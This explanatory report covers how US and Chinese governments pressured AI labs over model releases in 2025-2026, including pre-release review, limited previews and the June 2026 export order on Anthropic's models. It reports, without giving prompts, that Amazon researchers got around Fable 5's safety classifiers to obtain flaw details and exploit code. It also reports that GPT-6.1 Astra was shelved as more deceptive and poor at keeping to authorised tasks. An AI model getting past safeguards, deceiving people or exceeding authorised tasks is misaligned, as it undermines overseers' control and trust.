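# Political pressure on AI model releases, and how developers choose between domestic and foreign models

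## How AI models are released and who puts pressure on the labs

A large language model is an AI system that writes text and computer code in reply to written requests. To make one, a company, called a "lab" in the industry, adjusts billions of numerical values until the system's answers are good. These values are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American labs, and the Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Developers at other companies use these models to build products such as coding assistants and customer-service tools.

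For most of the industry's history, the labs alone decided how to release their models. In 2025 and 2026, the US and Chinese governments began to take part in those decisions, occasionally by legal order but more often by request.

### What a lab decides

When a model is ready, the lab must decide who can use it and when, whether to publish the weights, and what to charge.

Most people use a model through an app, and most developers use one through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. A model is closed if it is available only through the lab's own service or an approved cloud provider. The lab can give everyone access at once or begin with a limited preview for selected organisations. It can also block particular countries or customers.

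If the lab publishes a model's weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it, subject to a licence. A company that runs the downloaded model on machines it owns or rents is self-hosting, and its requests never reach the lab. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, compares an open-weight model to a finished cake that the recipient can decorate. A fully open-source model is more like the recipe, because it comes with the training code and data, which few labs release.

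Licences also differ in the conditions they set. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes openness as a gradient. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the same licence but added a requirement that companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, credit the model.

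Labs usually bill by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long, and charge more for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists the largest of three new models at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and the smallest at $1 and $6. A lab that publishes its weights has less control over price, because any cloud company the licence allows can host the same model and charge less. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese labs accept this because they hope many users will later buy their other services.

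### Which decisions a lab can take back

A lab can change its prices whenever its contracts allow, and it can also withdraw and restore access to its models. Two examples of changes in access come from the summer of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after opening a limited preview. The US Commerce Department dropped its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

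Suspending access to a model is reversible for the lab, but not for its customers. A developer whose product ran on Fable 5 had to move to another model or wait. Moving has a switching cost, the money and time it takes to replace one model with another in a working product, and the developer doesn't recover it when access returns.

A lab cannot recall model weights once it has published them. It can delete its download page and put a stricter licence on the next version, but the copies already on other people's machines keep working. The lab also loses most of its means of preventing misuse. On its own service, it can run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests or answers. It can update them when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Downloaded weights don't include these classifiers, and Baker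 McKenzie warns that bad actors can remove the safeguards built into the model itself.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI in October 2026 but left out technology that open-source releases had already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

A lab that keeps a model's weights private can publish them later. Baidu did so in June 2025 with its Ernie 4.5 models, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary AI. But a lab cannot make weights private again once it has published them. A government can therefore act against a closed model after its release, but it has to act against an open-weight model before release or else focus on the people who use it.

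### DeepSeek R1 and the American response

Only engineers and a few policy specialists paid attention to open weights until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup spun out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem step by step before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. DeepSeek also published smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities. Some of these were built on Llama models from Meta, an American company.

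Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs train on, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. The US government also had reason for alarm. It had restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training such models since October 2022, yet a Chinese lab had released a strong model that anyone could get for free. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that users liked R1 because it was free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, not because it was the best model for every purpose.

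They also found that DeepSeek reached this point with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after the lab's previous model attracted wide attention. There is little evidence that R1 came about for political reasons, though its political effects were large.

The Trump administration responded in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which is included in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan gives commercial and scientific reasons for wanting open models. Startups can use them without depending on one supplier, businesses can keep sensitive data in house, and researchers need access to weights for rigorous experiments. The plan adds that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value".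 It concludes that America needs leading open models "founded on American values".

The administration proposed comparatively mild remedies. It would make computing power easier for startups and academics to buy, widen researchers' access to private computing and models through a national pilot programme, publish a new research strategy, and encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. The plan left the choice between open and closed models "fundamentally up to the developer". FedScoop (2025) called the plan's endorsement of open models strong, but the plan did not specifically urge federal agencies to use them.

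The plan also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. In mid-2025, then, the policy was to compete with Chinese open models and to study them. A year later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that parts of the administration had tried to introduce de facto bans.

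### Where the pressure comes from

In the United States, most of the political pressure on labs comes from the executive branch. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for labs to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before broader release (Fortune, 2026). The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which officials judge capable enough in cyber tasks to need review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What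 Should Be Done* (2026), nonetheless both call the result de facto licensing.

Much of the rest happens in conversation. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" in which officials intervene case by case without spelling out the rules.

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it gives controlled technology to foreign persons or countries. They also cover deemed exports, where a company gives the technology to a foreign national inside the country, so a lab can break the rules without sending anything abroad. The Commerce Department runs this system and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to export to.

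The federal government can put pressure on labs through its purchasing. The Action Plan calls for federal contracts to go only to developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Trump put this into an executive order the same day the plan was released. A lab can refuse these terms, but it would lose the government as a customer.

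Congress can legislate, and its advisers shape what its members worry about. One of these advisers, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, published *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which argues that Chinese labs' low prices and open weights speed up adoption abroad, and that adoption in turn improves the models. The paper doesn't bind any lab, but it presents low prices, which customers would count as a benefit, as a strategic concern.

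In China, the main pressure on labs comes from government ministries. The commerce and science ministries jointly proposed the export controls of October 2026, and companies had to start registering certain overseas technology transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state media announced that the labs DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Officials can also put pressure on individual employees. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that some AI specialists at private firms now need official approval to travel abroad.

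The state is an investor and a customer as well. Z.ai's funders include state entities, and at least 72 local governments had deployed DeepSeek's models, according to one count from March 2025. A state shareholding gives officials a way to influence a lab, but it doesn't show that they influenced a particular release, which is usually harder to establish.

Commercial rivalry can lead labs to the same decisions as political pressure, which makes their motives harder to identify. Baidu published its weights while Beijing was promoting open-source AI, but its rivals' free models were also winning users, and Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change to competitive pressure. A lab's own caution can also look like a response to politics. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which had powerful cybersecurity abilities, to selected partners only. Two months later OpenAI did much the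 same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a developer without access to either model would have seen no difference between the two restrictions.

### Four grades of evidence

Some claims that politics caused a release decision are much better supported than others, so it helps to sort them by type of evidence, from strongest to weakest.

1. A legal order: in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company announced that an export control directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that it was cutting off every customer in order to comply.
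2. A request that the lab acknowledges: OpenAI wrote that it was starting GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the US government's request.
3. A report from unnamed sources: Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters story in which three people described talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to top models.
4. An inference from timing: Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights went public around the time of the October proposals, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted, and one could guess that Z.ai was hurrying to get ahead of the rules, but only the calendar suggests it.

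Even grade 1 can be incomplete. The government did not publish the Fable 5 directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so the public knew its terms mainly from Anthropic, which was objecting to it. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). This confirms that there was an order, but the account of the government's reasons still comes from Anthropic.

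The grades rank the evidence, not the force of the pressure. OpenAI described its preview as voluntary, but a lab may not feel free to refuse a request just after a competitor has lost its best models to an order. A grade 3 report of talks also can't establish how the talks will end. The controls that Beijing proposed three months after the Reuters story did not restrict access through APIs, websites and apps.

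A claim can also move to a better grade. On 25 June 2026 the GPT-5.6 request was grade 3, because The Information had it from two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed it the next day, which made it grade 2. Other claims stay at the same grade. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) recounts that two people told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, and that a White House official replied that it does not approve releases. The two people's claim remains at grade 3 because no document or lab has confirmed it.

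## Limited previews and government review before release

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic presented the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as its own decision. Mythos is a general-purpose model but unusually good at security work. In a few weeks it found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Criminals could use the same skill, so Anthropic announced on 7 April that it didn't plan to make the model generally available.

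Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that got first access to Mythos Preview, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A startup could not buy the model for an ordinary coding product. The selected organisations were to scan their own systems and open-source code, and fix the flaws they found before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage for this work.

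In June Anthropic applied this arrangement to a product line, selling one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards. When its safety classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic said this affects fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

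This split restricts one capability and leaves the rest of the model on sale. The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be obvious to a developer building a security scanner but hardly noticeable to one building a customer-service tool. The arrangement depends on the classifiers resisting jailbreaks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Within days, a Commerce Department order forced both versions off the market.

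Anthropic itself chose to hold Mythos back, but it later involved the government in some decisions about access. It launched Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government" and said it would add users in consultation with officials. By 6 October it had a more regular system, in which security teams could apply for access at three tiers.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Federal testing of new models began before Mythos. Starting in 2024, CAISI and its predecessor had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed up. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

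The White House wanted a more formal process that involved the intelligence agencies. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller lab, Reflection AI, on a planned executive order, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony that week but cancelled it hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly telephoned to object. Their loudest complaint was that reviews would slow American labs in the race with China. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, finds it more revealing that they also worried a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

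Trump signed the order twelve days later, on 2 June. Its text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). But the objectors did win a shorter lead time. The original draft asked labs to hand over models up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and the signed order asks for up to 30.

The procedure, in the text that the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works like this:

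1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are above it and therefore count as covered frontier models.
2. A lab can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
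4. The lab and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order describes steps 2 to 4 as voluntary, and the clause denying any licensing power applies to the whole procedure.

The order's 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so a lab could comply and still keep ordinary customers waiting much longer than a month. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that nobody has defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends.

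A lab also has little recourse under the order. Tillipman points out that the text doesn't require the NSA director to wait for a lab to volunteer before designating its model. A closing provision states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. OpenAI accepted the order but wanted a different agency in charge, and asked for civilian oversight through CAISI in a policy paper released the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

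### GPT-5.6, reviewed before there were rules

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in late June, more than a month before the framework was due. It showed officials the model and its release plans, and they asked the company to release the model to a small group first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the change on 26 June in a post that began "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

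OpenAI's own safety rules did not require the limited preview. The company judged that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was below the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI cited the remaining uncertainty as a reason for a phased release but attributed the limited preview to the government's request.

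About 20 customers got access to the limited preview. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described them as approved by the administration. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Whether the lab or the government chose the customers depends on whether officials could remove names from the list or only received it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written an AI bill, complained that appointees were deciding who got access "company by company".

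OpenAI complied but objected in the same announcement, writing that this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

Customers were unlikely to get an official view of GPT-5.6's risks. A week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. CAISI's testing continued, and it could test the model under its existing agreement with OpenAI.

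On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the way for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. A White House official disputed that there had been any "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need permission. The official may well be right about the law, but OpenAI and its customers still waited until the government had withdrawn its objection.

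### The framework that the White House won't publish

The order gave agencies 60 days to write the framework, and on 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. Companies had commented on an earlier draft, but officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the final text at the meeting. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that even participating companies were essentially working from memory.

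The public therefore has only grade 3 evidence about the contents, from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the text doesn't clearly define either condition. One source later summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

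The same people said that during the 30 days the model would stay in a high-security environment, only some employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They also encouraged labs to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release. This makes the test more useful but probably lengthens the delay, because a lab can keep developing an early version during the review but has less left to do on a nearly finished one.

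People who otherwise want different things have complained about the secrecy. Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and wrote that the country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. That would be a failure even by the administration's own standards, since a voluntary system only works if labs know how to join it. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies also faced a lawsuit by early September.

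None of this had changed the White House's position by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The position was still the same on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Releases from August to December

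GPT-6 Astra was the first big test of the new arrangement. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place. According to a White House official cited in Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. OpenAI initiated this slowdown itself, whereas the government had initiated the one for GPT-5.6.

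By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The administration also reviewed Astra. Altman confirmed this in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), where he said the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

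OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September combined the methods used in the spring and summer. A limited number of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards on the general version, including monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools.

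OpenAI warned that those safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse, even in work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but through the API the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company whose product runs long tasks on Astra therefore needs a plan for interruptions, even though it nominally has full access to the model.

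OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. No government request has come to light in this case, and a government review might well have missed the problem, because the order's benchmark measures skill at cyber tasks and a model can be deceptive without being any better at them.

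OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic kept its two-version system. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable for general use and Mythos for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which can apply for access. By late 2026, tiered access had become a normal way to sell a very capable American model. It is harder to tell how much federal review affects a model's timetable, because the framework is secret and the public learns about a review only if a lab or an official mentions it.

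### Why labs agree to a voluntary review

Companies had some ordinary reasons to join. Those that joined early could help write the terms, and a working voluntary system is a good argument against a compulsory one. Altman publicly praised the order for getting "the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

Tillipman argues that most of the remaining pressure on developers to submit models for review comes from federal purchasing. The big labs already sell to the government and want to sell more, and an agency doesn't need licensing powers to decide what it buys. It can require a review as a condition of bidding. It can also score suppliers higher if their models have been reviewed, which changes behaviour before anyone announces a rule. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, developed this way. It began as guidance to agencies, became in practice a requirement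 for selling to them, and was later written into statute.

Such conditions can affect developers who have never dealt with the federal government. A defence contractor that has to certify its AI suppliers will pass the obligation on to its subcontractors, who will pass it on to the companies whose software they use. A startup's customer could then insist that it choose a model that has gone through the federal process.

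The government can also punish developers, as it did with the June order against Anthropic's models and, before that, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute began in February over the terms on which Anthropic would provide AI for classified systems. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which allows it to exclude a supplier from defence work on security grounds. The administration also ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems around the same time.

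Anthropic sued, and by 23 June, when Tillipman was writing, a court had temporarily blocked both the label and the government-wide ban, though litigation continued on several fronts. The Center for American Progress described the administration as still fighting for the label in August. On 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The label's legal status was unsettled, so anyone who builds on Claude for defence customers should check it again before signing a contract. Even if Anthropic wins, every other lab will have seen it spend most of a year in litigation with one of its largest potential customers.

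The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment, but how much that influenced OpenAI in June can only be inferred. OpenAI said it cooperated because this was the quickest way to a broad release, but a lab that expected an export order if it refused would reach the same conclusion.

### Licensing in practice, and the case for review

A licensing system makes an activity unlawful until the government permits it. The United States has no such system for AI models, because OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step by the government amounts to licensing. It argues that the steps together will lead a lab to behave much as if it needed a licence, because the government sets a secret standard, influences who gets early access, and has shown that it can remove a model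 whose release it dislikes.

I think a fair reading has to grant most of this.

The GPT-5.6 sequence fits the description closely. Astra fits it less well, because OpenAI delayed the model based on its own tests and would probably have done so without any framework.

The critics disagree about the remedy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy. He objects to the burden as well as the secrecy. The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. Without public rules, it argues, a president could give one political party early access to a new model, or delay a company's release while a competitor that his family had invested in went ahead. It doesn't allege that either has happened. It also accepts that a government may sometimes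 need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

De Mooy argues for government review but criticises this version of it. Governments have examined technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades, and a model that can break into well-protected systems belongs in that category. Keeping the tests secret is also reasonable, because a lab that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But export rules have long combined secret assessment with public thresholds. For encryption products, the government published the key lengths that triggered controls, so a company could work out its obligations in advance. De Mooy wants similar public thresholds for AI, along with written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default when the review period ends.

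The best argument for making review mandatory is that a voluntary framework can't guarantee any of that. De Mooy cites a Congressional Research Service report that raises the question of whether a statute should require review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues that the country shouldn't accept the outputs of AI systems entirely on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

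A law would take away labs' option of refusing, but the events of June suggest that this option was of little use. In exchange, labs could get a deadline and a way to appeal, and the developers who depend on the labs would get a release date they could plan around. The main risk is that Congress could write a bad law, with a threshold that goes out of date or a review that takes too long, and a statute is harder to correct than an informal arrangement. Thierer's worry about burden would then be stronger.

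### How much time a preview buys

A preview is supposed to give defenders a head start. Through Glasswing, about 150 organisations had used Mythos Preview by June and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, and the head start is useful only to the extent that defenders finish the repairs before attackers have similar tools.

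The head start was short. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, while generating about a third as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a closed American model, with its own classifiers and account checks. In September, an open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese lab also known as Z.ai, matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. This mattered more because no lab or government could then withdraw the capability.

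Defenders had five to six months between the Mythos announcement and the Zhipu finding. This is only one case, and the Zhipu model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but may not match it at other tasks. American labs had also advanced by then, and Astra was already past the level that OpenAI calls Critical. A full 30-day government review would take up about a fifth of a window that long, and the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 would take up less than a tenth.

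A preview can be worthwhile if participants use the time to repair software, as Glasswing's members were supposed to. It is much harder to justify as a way to keep a capability from people who would misuse it, because other labs, including ones the US government can't ask to wait, reach the same level within months. The choice of partners probably matters more than the preview's exact length. Outsiders can't check whether a group of twenty unnamed customers includes the maintainers of the most widely used software.

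## The June 2026 export order and limits on who may use American models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two models that Anthropic had already launched, based on the user's nationality. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

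### From launch to restoration

Relations between Anthropic and the government were strained before Fable 5 launched. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive Mythos. The company then added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

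Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

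Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut both off for everyone.

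Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the requirement for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The exemption covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick dropped the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

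### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic could not comply by blocking access from other countries, because under the deemed-export rule a French engineer working in Texas counted as a foreign user, as did many of Anthropic's own staff. Checking passports would not have settled every case either, since the legal definition of a foreign person excludes foreigners who are lawful residents of the United States.

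The order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. This was technically the company's own choice, since an American-only service was possible in principle. The arrangement of 26 June was a small version of such a service, but it relied on a list of approved organisations and took two weeks to negotiate.

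### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let outsiders examine its legal claims. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security found no precedent for one that covered every foreign national.

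Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported offensive abilities give the military-intelligence concern some factual basis. But that provision names specific countries, and the order applied equally to people from other countries, such as Canada and Japan.

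A more basic question is whether letting someone use a model exports anything. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a release, citing a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology doesn't reveal it. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown points out that they are still on the bureau's website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors didn't think BIS already had it.

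Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, then selling answers gives away part of the technology. But the rules for a similar case weaken this argument. They exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

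The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter applied the licence requirement to the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

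Under the published rules, then, the critics have the stronger legal case. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement seven days later, which removed the immediate need for a ruling, but it did not give up the theory that access can count as an export. Mayer Brown warns that if the theory is correct, BIS could send a similar letter to any company that sells online access to AI tools for finding software flaws.

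### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argued that none of this required Fable. It gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access to routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution, but not to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

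This is good evidence about the reported result, but Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was trying to restore access to its product, and its account became less favourable over time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) described the technique as finding a few minor, previously known flaws. The company acknowledged the exploit code only in its fuller account on 30 June.

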